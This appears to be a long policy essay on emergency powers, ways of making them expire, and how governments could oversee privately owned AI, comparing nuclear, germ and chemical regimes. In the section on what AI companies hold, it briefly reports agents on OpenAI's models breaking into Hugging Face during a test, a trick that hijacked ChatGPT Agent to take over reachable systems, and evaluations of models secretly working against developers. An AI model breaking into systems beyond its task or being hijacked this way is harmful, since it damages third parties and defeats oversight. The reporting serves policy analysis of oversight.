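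David Cole and Stephen Holmes, also law professors, replied that rules improve emergency decisions. Holmes compared the government to emergency room staff, who check a patient's blood type before a transfusion even when they are in a hurry, because people under pressure make mistakes. Cole argued that officials are more careful when they expect to justify themselves in court, and that court decisions after one crisis restrain governments in the next.

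The historical evidence on whether officials know best is mixed. Cambridge's health board was right about vaccination, and people could have died if a judge had overruled it. In Korematsu's case, the government knew more than the judges but used that advantage to mislead them. This is the best evidence against broad deference, because judges who promise to accept the government's account give it less reason to be honest.

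Posner and Vermeule are right that courts usually rule late. Milligan's case was decided after the Civil War ended, and Korematsu's after the Army had held families in camps for more than two years. But the steel case shows that judges can rule quickly. The strike that followed lasted about seven weeks and stopped the production of a great deal of steel, but the military disaster Truman had predicted did not happen.

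The claim that emergency powers fade is only partly true. The government closed the camps, and Congress apologised and paid survivors in 1988. But in 1927, when there was no emergency, the Supreme Court relied on *Jacobson*, which had upheld a $5 fine, to approve forced sterilisation. States sterilised tens of thousands of people in the following decades.

Cole and Holmes's claim that rules improve decisions is plausible but harder to prove, because these cases show only what went wrong without good rules. A protocol written for one kind of AI model might also be wrong for the next. The cases best support a compromise in which officials can act first on a technical judgement but must show a judge their evidence within days, in secret if necessary. The judge could defer to the officials on how serious the danger is, but would decide independently whether there is any evidence for it.

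### Model health powers

Public health lawyers had a similar argument after the anthrax attacks of 2001. Lawrence Gostin of Georgetown University led the drafting of the Model State Emergency Health Powers Act, a template for state laws. Once a governor declared a health emergency, the act would let officials take over hospitals, require medical examinations, and quarantine people who might spread a disease. Gostin argued that existing state laws were old, inconsistent, and often did not address patients' rights. His draft required officials to use the least restrictive means necessary. They could quarantine someone immediately if delay would be dangerous, but had to ask a court within ten days for permission to continue.

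George Annas, a health law professor at Boston University, thought the draft addressed the wrong problem. He argued that people had generally wanted help after the attacks and had not resisted it, and that threatening them with force would make them trust doctors less. He also objected that the draft protected officials from lawsuits over many of their mistakes. Many states still adopted parts of the draft.

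Annas had good evidence that cooperation can work. When smallpox reached New York City in 1947, about six million people lined up for vaccination within a month, without any general order. In San Francisco in 1900, by contrast, residents of Chinatown hid sick relatives from officials they had reason to fear. But some people will refuse to cooperate, and Gostin was right that officials need a clear law before that happens.

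Kaci Hickox's case supports both the inclusion of hearings in Gostin's draft and Annas's suspicion of officials. Hickox, a nurse, returned from treating Ebola patients in Sierra Leone in October 2014. New Jersey held her in a tent for several days although she had no symptoms, and Maine then tried to confine her to her home. A Maine judge heard the evidence and lifted most of the restrictions within a day, because people without symptoms do not spread Ebola. He ordered her to accept daily monitoring, and she never developed the disease.

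## How can an emergency power be made to end?

A judge ended Kaci Hickox's confinement after looking at the evidence, but national emergencies in the United States usually end only when a President chooses to end them. According to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026), the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, counted 51 in force on 5 November 2026. The oldest, which President Carter declared over Iran in 1979, has lasted 47 years. President Clinton declared one over the spread of weapons of mass destruction in 1994, and President Trump renewed it in November 2025. He also renewed the emergency over the attacks of September 2001 for the 25th year in a row, according to Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*.

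### Why American emergencies last

Congress tried to solve this problem in 1976 with the National Emergencies Act. A Senate committee had set out to study how to end the only emergency it knew of, which President Truman had declared in 1950 over "communist imperialism", and found three more, one dating from the banking crisis of 1933. The Act ended all four. It also let Congress end any later emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each chamber and which the President cannot veto.

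The Supreme Court removed that device in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and immigration officials had agreed to let him stay. The House of Representatives then voted to deport him under a law that allowed either chamber to overrule such decisions. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the President. In 1985 Congress therefore replaced the concurrent resolution in the emergencies act with a joint resolution, which a President can veto.

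A President who wants to keep an emergency will normally veto a resolution to end it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border but could not override his veto, according to *Спецрежимный президент*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) lists 16 resolutions to end an emergency since 1976, only one of which became law. That resolution ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, a month before President Biden had planned to end it. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 but will be well short of two-thirds.

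Under the act's fast track, a committee has 15 days to report one of these resolutions and the full chamber has three more to vote, so a resolution could pass both chambers in 36 days. But each chamber can change its own rules. In March 2025 the House decided that no day in the rest of that year's session would count toward the deadlines for resolutions against the emergencies behind President Trump's tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. A resolution on the Canadian emergency, introduced that month, did not pass the House until 11 February 2026. Congress Docket's *Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025* shows that the Senate sent it to a committee the next day and had taken no further action by June.

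The act also requires both chambers to meet every six months to consider whether an emergency should end. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1980. The Congressional Research Service found no record of another such review in the next quarter-century.

By contrast, a President can renew an emergency with very little effort. Each emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the preceding 90 days, the President publishes a notice continuing it. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists an emergency over Russian uranium that lapsed this way in 2013, but President Obama had already declared another that protected the same property. An emergency over Iran's oil industry technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the notice was late, and President Trump renewed it.

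Presidents keep renewing emergencies because useful powers usually depend on them, most often economic sanctions. From 2001 to 2018, the whole system of export controls depended on an emergency declaration because Congress had let the ordinary law expire. President Trump renewed that emergency in August 2025, seven years after Congress passed a permanent replacement for the expired law. Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official quoted by Truthout, said the terrorism sanctions of 2001 became permanent because "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic."

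### Three ways to make them stop

Most reformers would reverse the default, so that an emergency ends unless Congress votes to continue it. *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (Aftergood, 2019) describes an early version of the best-known bill, the ARTICLE ONE Act, under which an emergency would expire after 30 days unless Congress approved it. This is compatible with *Chadha* because Congress would use the full lawmaking process to continue an emergency instead of to end one. The need for the President's signature would not be an obstacle, since the President wants the emergency.

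The U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), a draft dated June, would require an executive order and a new vote of approval for every renewal. The idea has support in both parties. *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*, an article by the conservative campaign group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, reports that committees in both chambers advanced an earlier version in December 2024 with only one vote against. That version did not become law.

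Two law professors, Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin, would give a President only 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session, which is shorter than the bill's period. They also call for "strong, nondeferential judicial review" in the abstract on Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026). Earlier versions of the ARTICLE ONE Act exempted emergencies that relied only on IEEPA, the economic sanctions law, as most of those now in force do. But Somin would end measures under IEEPA after 30 or 60 days unless Congress extended them. The difference matters for AI because IEEPA is one of the laws a President would be most likely to use against a model that foreigners have stolen or misused.

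Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a stricter version, which he called a "supermajoritarian escalator", in "The Emergency Constitution" (2004), written with a second large terrorist attack in mind. The President could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of Congress could then extend the emergency for two months, but the next two months would take 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent. Ackerman expected the governing party to go on supporting its President, so he wanted extensions to depend more on the opposition's consent as the first shock passed. South Africa's constitution raises the threshold only once. Its National Assembly can extend a state of emergency the first time by a simple majority, for up to three months, and after that only by 60 percent.

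The weakness of Ackerman's plan in the United States is that he meant to put it in an ordinary statute. A President and a bare majority in Congress could repeal it or pass a new law granting the same power with no end date, though they would at least have to do so openly.

Oren Gross, another law professor, argued in "Chaos and Rules" (2003) that emergency powers should not be in the law, because powers written for a crisis spread into normal times. He proposed that officials who believe only an illegal act can prevent a disaster should break the law, admit it publicly, and ask for forgiveness. Congress might then pass an act protecting them, or prosecutors and juries might decline to punish them. If the public refused to forgive them, they would go to prison or lose their jobs. President Lincoln did something like this in 1861, when he enlarged the army without authority and then asked Congress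 to approve it, which it did.

Under Gross's model, no emergency power needs to end because nobody ever has one. The next official to act takes the same risk. But the people judging the act may be as frightened as those who committed it. The model also works badly for orders to companies. Agents could break into a data centre and cut its electricity, but a company could ignore an openly illegal order.

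### Britain and Canada

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations on almost any subject when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. Human welfare includes health services and supplies of energy, water and money, so a large AI-driven cyberattack could qualify. The need must be urgent, the regulations must be proportionate, and existing law must be unable to achieve the same result in time. Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as practicable, and they lapse unless both Houses approve them within seven days. Even if approved, they expire after 30 days, although ministers may then make new ones. The regulations cannot amend the Human Rights Act, ban strikes, or create an offence punishable by more than three months in prison.

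Strict limits like these restrain a government only if it has no easier law to use, and they may have made the act unattractive. During the COVID-19 pandemic, ministers relied mainly on a 1984 public health law, which let them impose a lockdown first and wait up to 28 days, excluding recesses, for Parliament's approval.

Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 replaced a wartime law that the government had used to detain hundreds of people in 1970, after separatists in Quebec kidnapped a diplomat and a minister. It distinguishes four kinds of emergency and gives each a different length:

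| Kind | Typical cause | Length before renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Public welfare | Disease, natural disaster, serious accident | 90 days |
| Public order | Sabotage, political violence | 30 days |
| International | Coercion or force from abroad | 60 days |
| War | War | 120 days |

The cabinet must ask both Houses to confirm its declaration within seven sitting days, and the emergency ends at once if either House rejects the declaration. Ten senators or 20 members of the House of Commons can also force a debate on ending the emergency. The cabinet must open an inquiry within 60 days of the emergency's end, and the report must reach Parliament within 360 days of the emergency's end.

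The government first used the act on 14 February 2022, after protesters against COVID-19 rules had blockaded central Ottawa and several border crossings. It banned some gatherings and had banks freeze protesters' accounts. A week later the Commons approved the emergency by 185 votes to 151. The government revoked it on 23 February, while the Senate was still debating. The government said the danger had passed, but it may also have wanted to avoid a difficult vote.

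Justice Paul Rouleau, who led the inquiry, questioned the Prime Minister in public hearings. In February 2023 he concluded, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal test. A Federal Court judge disagreed in January 2024. He ruled that the decision was unreasonable because the government had not shown that ordinary laws were inadequate, and that some measures violated constitutional rights. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld that result in January 2026. The court rulings will make the next cabinet more careful, but the first ruling came almost two years after the accounts were unfrozen.

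### A shutdown order over 180 days

Suppose that on day 0 a President declares an emergency and orders an American company to keep its model offline because a foreign intelligence service has been using it to sabotage hospitals. Assume the order is lawful, Congress is in session, the 30-day proposal has no exemption for IEEPA, and the President wants to keep the order in force for at least six months. If Canadian hospitals faced the same attack, Canada's cabinet could declare a public order emergency, which would allow it to restrict the use of specified property.

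Under current American law, an emergency order can continue without a vote in Congress. If an opponent introduced a resolution to end the order on day 1 and both chambers met every deadline, it would reach the President around day 37. If the President vetoed it, 34 senators would be enough to sustain the veto and keep the order in force. Around day 180, both chambers are supposed to consider a vote on ending the order, but they would probably ignore this duty. The order would continue until day 365, when the President could renew it.

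Under the 30-day proposal, both chambers would have to approve the emergency by day 30, or the order would end. The President would then need no further vote until about a year had passed, so only one vote would be required by day 180.

Under Ackerman's plan, if Congress first voted on day 14, continuing the order would require the votes of 60 percent of each chamber on day 74 (261 representatives and 60 senators) and 70 percent on day 134 (305 and 70). So 31 senators could end the order on day 134, whereas under current law 34 senators could keep it in force. On day 180, the President would be two weeks from needing 80 percent.

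Under Canadian law, both Houses would vote on the emergency within about ten days. The cabinet could then extend it for 30 days at a time, asking both Houses to confirm each extension. If a vote never took place, as in the Senate in 2022, the order would apparently stand until the current 30 days ran out.

| | Current American law | 30-day proposal | Ackerman's plan | Canadian law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
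| First required vote | None | By day 30 | By about day 14 | Within seven sitting days |
| Who votes | Congress, if it wants to end the order | Both chambers, by simple majority | Both chambers, by simple majority | Both Houses, by simple majority |
| Later votes by day 180 | A six-month review, usually ignored | None | Day 74 (60%), day 134 (70%) | After each 30-day continuation |
| If nobody acts | Runs to day 365 | Ends on day 30 | Ends on about day 14 | Ends on day 30 |

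### Would a legislature ever refuse?

Sceptics reply that these votes would be a formality, because frightened legislators approve whatever a government requests. France's experience supports this view. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, its parliament extended a state of emergency six times. Just before the emergency ended two years later, parliament moved several emergency powers, including house searches and restrictions on suspects' movements, into ordinary law. In 2006, the US Congress likewise made permanent most of the temporary powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001.

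Deadlines have still sometimes ended a power because Congress deadlocked over renewing it. In March 2020 the House and Senate could not agree on how to renew Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, which the FBI had used to obtain business records, and the power lapsed. Congress pays so little attention to most emergencies that many of the 51 would probably lapse under a deadline too, unless members renewed them all in one annual bill.

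But deadlock can also end a power that the country needs. The legal authority of the Homeland Security department's WMD office lapsed in December 2023 despite support from the administration and members of the House. Ackerman's plan increases this risk, since a fifth of the members of either chamber could eventually end an order against a model that was still dangerous, or demand something unrelated in return for their votes. If a danger will last for years, Congress should deal with it in an ordinary law, with hearings and a right of appeal, well before the required majority reaches 80 percent.

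### Emergencies that last hours

Fixed time limits of several weeks suit wars and epidemics, which develop slowly enough for a legislature to follow, but an AI incident might be over in an afternoon. No legislature could vote in time on the six-hour decision about the Texas training run. The Commerce Department's controls on Anthropic lasted only 18 days, so they would have ended before a 30-day deadline, but not before Braver and Somin's.

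None of the proposals would have applied, because Commerce used an export control law that requires no emergency. Officials could avoid a strict emergency law by using another statute, as British ministers did in 2020. To prevent this, Congress could apply the time limit to any federal order that takes a model offline, whichever statute the order relies on.

That period could initially be measured in hours. For example, an official might be able to shut down a model for 72 hours on a written technical finding, and then need a judge's permission to continue. Congress would vote only if the order lasted beyond two weeks. The law would also have to bar officials from reissuing an order on the same facts, or they could renew it every 72 hours indefinitely. Gross's model might cover the rare case in which even a written finding would take too long.

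An expiry date does not help with damage that officials cannot undo. Under the current act, ending an emergency does not affect actions already taken (U.S. House of Representatives, *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*). If the government had ordered a company to delete its model weights, the company would get nothing back. Temporary orders should therefore be limited to steps that officials can reverse, such as disconnecting a model.

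Short deadlines could also make officials too willing to act, because a power that expires in three days may seem harmless enough to try. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warned that fear of AI could make emergency powers normal before any emergency has occurred. A compulsory inquiry like Canada's would give officials with a weak case a reason to hesitate if it published an account of the evidence behind every shutdown, however brief.

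## How can government prepare for dangers in technology that companies own?

Officials trying to stop an AI emergency in its first hours, and investigators examining it later, would depend on records held by a private company. American governments have faced this problem before with uranium, germs and industrial chemicals. They have owned the technology, licensed and inspected its owners, set security rules for its sites, or asked for cooperation. A useful arrangement lets officials learn of a danger in time and act on it without depending on the people they oversee.

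### State monopoly

In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and Congress hoped to keep it that way. The Atomic Energy Act of that year gave the federal government ownership of all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb, and of nearly every plant able to produce it. The act also moved control of the nuclear program from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and it made information about making nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone came up with it.

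Companies still did much of the work. General Electric, for example, ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State as a contractor, but owned neither the reactors nor the plutonium. The commission could therefore easily find out about a danger or shut down a reactor. It was harder for the public to learn about dangers. In December 1949 Hanford's operators deliberately released radioactive iodine over the surrounding countryside as part of an experiment in detecting Soviet plutonium plants, and people living nearby did not find out until 1986.

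By 1954 Congress wanted a nuclear power industry, and a new act let companies own and run reactors under licence. The commission now had the conflicting jobs of promoting nuclear power and deciding whether each reactor was safe. Critics complained that it played down its own researchers' doubts about emergency cooling systems. In 1974 Congress split it up. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took licensing and inspection, while research and weapons production went to a separate agency that later became part of the Energy Department. The President wants the Super Intelligence Force to do a similar pair of jobs, keeping America ahead in AI and reporting on the dangers.

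### Licensing and inspection

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a member of a white supremacist group, bought plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors could charge him only with fraud. Congress responded in 1996 by regulating transfers of dangerous germs. In 2002, after the anthrax letters, it regulated possession as well. A laboratory that holds any of several dozen listed germs and toxins must now register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Agriculture Department. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, inspectors visit, and the laboratory must immediately report any theft, loss or release.

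Inspectors can check whether a freezer is locked more easily than they can check whether a procedure works. In 2015 a private company in Maryland discovered that supposedly dead anthrax from the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah was alive. Dugway was a registered laboratory, but a Defense Department review found that it had sent live spores to 86 other laboratories over about a decade.

Chemical plants make declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention. For example, a factory that produces more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year must report it to the Commerce Department. Phosgene is used to make plastics, and armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. Declarations work fairly well for phosgene because production needs pipes, tanks and regular deliveries, which the treaty's inspectors can check against what the factory reported.

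### Site security rules

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which Congress authorised in 2006, dealt with the danger that terrorists would steal a company's chemicals or blow them up. Sites that held more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals reported them to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which sorted the riskiest sites into four tiers. Higher tiers had stricter standards for fences, computer security, staff checks and emergency plans. DHS could not require any particular measure, so a company could choose, for example, more guards or better locks, as long as the site met the standard. DHS could inspect sites, fine those that did not comply, and close any that still did not comply after that.

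The programme relied on companies to report themselves. In April 2013 a fertiliser store in West, Texas, caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people. Its owner had told a state agency about its large stock of ammonium nitrate but had not told DHS, whose officials did not know the site existed. DHS was also slow to approve sites' security plans, and had approved none by mid-2012.

By 2023 the programme covered about 3,200 sites and was working much better, but its legal authority expired that July. The House had voted 409 to 1 for an extension, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. DHS lost the power to demand reports, inspect sites or require companies to submit workers' names for checking against the terrorist watchlist. DHS said it had been inspecting about 160 sites and checking about 9,000 names a month, and that more than a third of inspections had found at least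 one security gap. Two years after the lapse, Congress had not restored the programme, and DHS could offer only voluntary help. Most sites probably kept their fences and cameras, but companies that started storing dangerous chemicals after July 2023 had no duty to tell DHS, so its list of sites became less accurate every month.

### Voluntary partnership

Officials usually learn of an attack on a bank or power company because the owner chooses to tell them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 made telling them less risky. If a company removes irrelevant personal details and shares technical signs of an attack, such as the internet address it came from, nobody can sue the company for sharing them. Competitors can also share this information with each other without breaking antitrust law. Officials must withhold the material from public records requests, and regulators generally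 may not use it against the company.

Companies can still choose not to share information. The DHS inspector general found that the number of warning signs shared through the department's automated system fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, largely because one large contributor stopped sharing them. The act lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress briefly extended it.

### What AI companies hold

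AI companies control more of what officials would need than chemical companies did. They employ most of the experts, own or rent the computers, and keep the step-by-step logs of what a model did. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts this with earlier technologies that the government helped to fund and develop. But the government does have some knowledge that companies lack. Nuclear weapons specialists at the Energy Department, for instance, evaluate Anthropic's models for nuclear risks.

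Sometimes the company does not know what its own model is doing. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then let in researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that a planned two-day visit became six days over three visits, and that OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only for the last visit, after the researchers had noticed gaps. The researchers had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than their own.

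In 2025, voluntary testing by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product already on sale that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the flaws, combined with a trick that hijacks the agent, let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent could reach. The attack worked in about half of attempts.

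*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a permanent channel for such cooperation. Developers would have to report dangerous capabilities to a Commerce Department office, which would forward each report to the agency responsible for that kind of threat. Outside researchers could also report, and the plan would borrow legal protections from the 2015 act. The paper estimates that the office could handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year for $8 million. But the plan built on the reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 order, which is no longer in force.

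### The White House Accord

Presidents have also asked AI companies for promises. By July 2024, 16 companies had accepted President Biden's voluntary safety commitments, as the White House (2024) noted when Apple joined. President Trump's version is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the executives who signed it with him:

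- Sundar Pichai of Google
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta
- Greg Brockman of OpenAI
- Elon Musk of xAI
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia

The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, instead of Brockman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

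The companies promised four layers of control. Engineers will monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in hacking, biology and chemistry. They will also make sure models do not break into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent committee of the board will receive both sets of findings and make sure managers fix any problems.

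None of this is legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, which could eventually become law. Until then, each company can choose its own auditor and what the auditor examines. The findings go to the company's board. None of the four layers requires anyone to send them to the government, so officials might not learn of a serious failure before the public does.

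The government's tests under the June executive order remain secret. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, found it "baffling" that the White House would not publish the testing framework it had reviewed with companies.

The accord has had some effect. In November OpenAI cited it when announcing agreements with four outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Federal Trade Commission might also sue a signatory that lied to customers about its audits.

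### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei had gone further on 12 September, proposing that every frontier AI company admit "embedded evaluators", a permanent team of outsiders with roughly an employee's access. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. Altman replied that OpenAI would adopt the same approach (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

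The first appointment drew criticism. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and agreed to pay for the work. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, and an open letter from evaluators had objected to such ties, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that in early October OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports, and Anthropic said the claim did not describe all of its discussions.

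Anthropic then offered much better terms to METR. On 15 October it gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR has been willing to disagree with the company. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low.

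OpenAI's agreements, signed on 16 November, are narrower.

| Evaluator | Main task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | A broader second assessment still needs agreement |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
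| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests | Six weeks; no publishing of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Watching and correcting models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell well short of Altman's promise, since none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could choose which employees the evaluators speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

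Access on these terms can still give outsiders information they would not otherwise have. In a separate 11-week investigation, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and described three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarised the results. However, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the company "redacted a lot", including what was driving the speedup, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the cause would help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason to withhold it from the public, but a federal planner would need to know it.

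Evaluators may also hold back to protect their access. METR and Redwood acknowledged that concern about deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents affected how they drafted and redacted their Hugging Face report. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks. Unlike METR, bank examiners work for the government, have a legal right to be there, and can get a regulator to order changes. METR can publish a warning, but Anthropic can end the arrangement.

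### A government-run AI project

Some people think the government should build the most advanced AI itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in "Situational Awareness" (2024) that no start-up could protect such valuable technology from Chinese spies, and predicted a government project by 2027 or 2028. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The commission's main aim was to reach advanced AI before China, but a public project could also improve preparedness. Officials would see every log, could quickly stop a training run, and would not need to keep up with commercial rivals.

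The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks because the government already owned the plants it kept in 1946, whereas today it would have to buy or seize data centres from companies and hire their staff to run them. A government monopoly would also not cover foreign developers or anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) that a Manhattan Project for AI could provoke rivals to sabotage it.

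Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research institute, worried more about the concentration of power at home. They argued in 2024 that merging the leading Western AI projects into one would remove the competitors that keep each other in check. A President who controlled the only frontier model would have an enormous advantage over Congress, the courts and political opponents. Hanford's neighbours waited 37 years to learn what the government had done, and an AI project run in similar secrecy could hide its accidents just as well. This seems the strongest reason against a monopoly.

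The administration has so far preferred to use what companies make. Through its Genesis Mission, it has told the Energy Department and science agencies to adopt AI, and officials met with 24 technology companies to coordinate the work, as Long (2025) reported in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives*. A more modest public project, which would not need to build the world's best model, would have its own computers and enough specialists to test models and reconstruct incidents. It would give officials a second opinion when a company insisted that nothing was wrong.

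### The four models applied to AI

Licensing would give officials a legal right to the information they now have to request. A developer might have to register before training a very large model, keep complete logs, admit inspectors and report incidents. A regulator could also stop the Texas training run quickly by suspending the developer's licence before holding a hearing.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used a power like this in March 1987, when it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control room operators slept on duty. The commission already had inspectors at the plant, but it acted on a tip. An AI regulator would probably need informants too, and CSET recommends a secure government line for employees and legal protection for those who use it. Inspectors at an AI company would also have to work with tests that are much less reliable than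 a radiation meter. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that results often reveal little about how a model will behave outside the test settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

Site security rules would be well suited to preventing the theft of model weights. The government could set stricter standards for data centres that hold more dangerous models, and let developers choose how to meet them. It should probably start soon, since CSET thinks it could take years just to make it possible to defend some models against foreign governments. The rules could also require a working shutdown switch, but they would do little about a model that misbehaves inside a secure data centre.

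| Model | Would officials learn in time? | Could they act? | Would they depend on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State monopoly | Usually, though the public might not | Yes, at once | For expert staff, and perhaps for computers |
| Licensing and inspection | More often than now, through logs, reports and tips | Yes, by suspending the licence | For technical knowledge |
| Site security rules | About weak defences and thefts, if sites report honestly | Yes, if a site breaks the rules | For accurate reports |
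| Voluntary partnership | Only if the company notices and decides to tell them | They can ask | Almost entirely |

Licensing combined with security rules looks best on the first two questions, provided that Congress does not let the authority lapse as it did for chemical plants. Dependence is harder to avoid. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors to another plant after at most seven years to keep them from growing too close to the people they inspect. An AI inspector would have a stronger reason to go easy on a company, because the company might offer them a much better-paid job. Congress could bar inspectors from working for companies they had recently inspected, but it would then have to pay them enough to take the government job.

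## Do controls on weapons materials work for technology that spreads and changes fast?

Licences and inspections are only useful if officials can find whoever has the dangerous technology. For nuclear weapons they usually can, because a bomb requires rare material and a large factory. Germs are harder to track. AI depends on both chips, which officials can count, and model weights, which anyone who has them can copy.

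### Why nuclear controls work

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and weapon designers generally want about 90 percent. Enriching uranium to that level usually takes thousands of centrifuges. The alternative, plutonium, requires a reactor and a heavily shielded chemical plant. A government that wants either material must build large facilities and buy unusual parts, so other governments have several chances to notice.

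Inspectors can also weigh the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb. A plant that starts the year with 500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, receives 300 and ships 280 should have 520 left. If inspectors find only 490, the plant's managers have to account for the missing 30 kilograms, roughly enough for a bomb.

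This accounting is less reliable at the biggest plants. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, could disappear and be indistinguishable from a measurement error. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and cloth swabs that pick up microscopic particles. In 2003 swabs from an Iranian enrichment plant revealed highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared, which Iran blamed on contaminated second-hand equipment.

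President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Alliances and threats explain some of the difference. Inspections have sometimes failed, most seriously in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that even this partial success took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They think it was possible only because it is so hard to build a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium.

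### Germs and synthetic DNA

Living organisms reproduce, so someone who steals a few cells from a laboratory can grow as many as they want. The theft would not noticeably shrink the laboratory's stock, so an inspector could not detect it by weighing the contents of a freezer. Vaccine factories and universities use the same fermenters and incubators that a weapons programme would, and none of this equipment gives off radiation.

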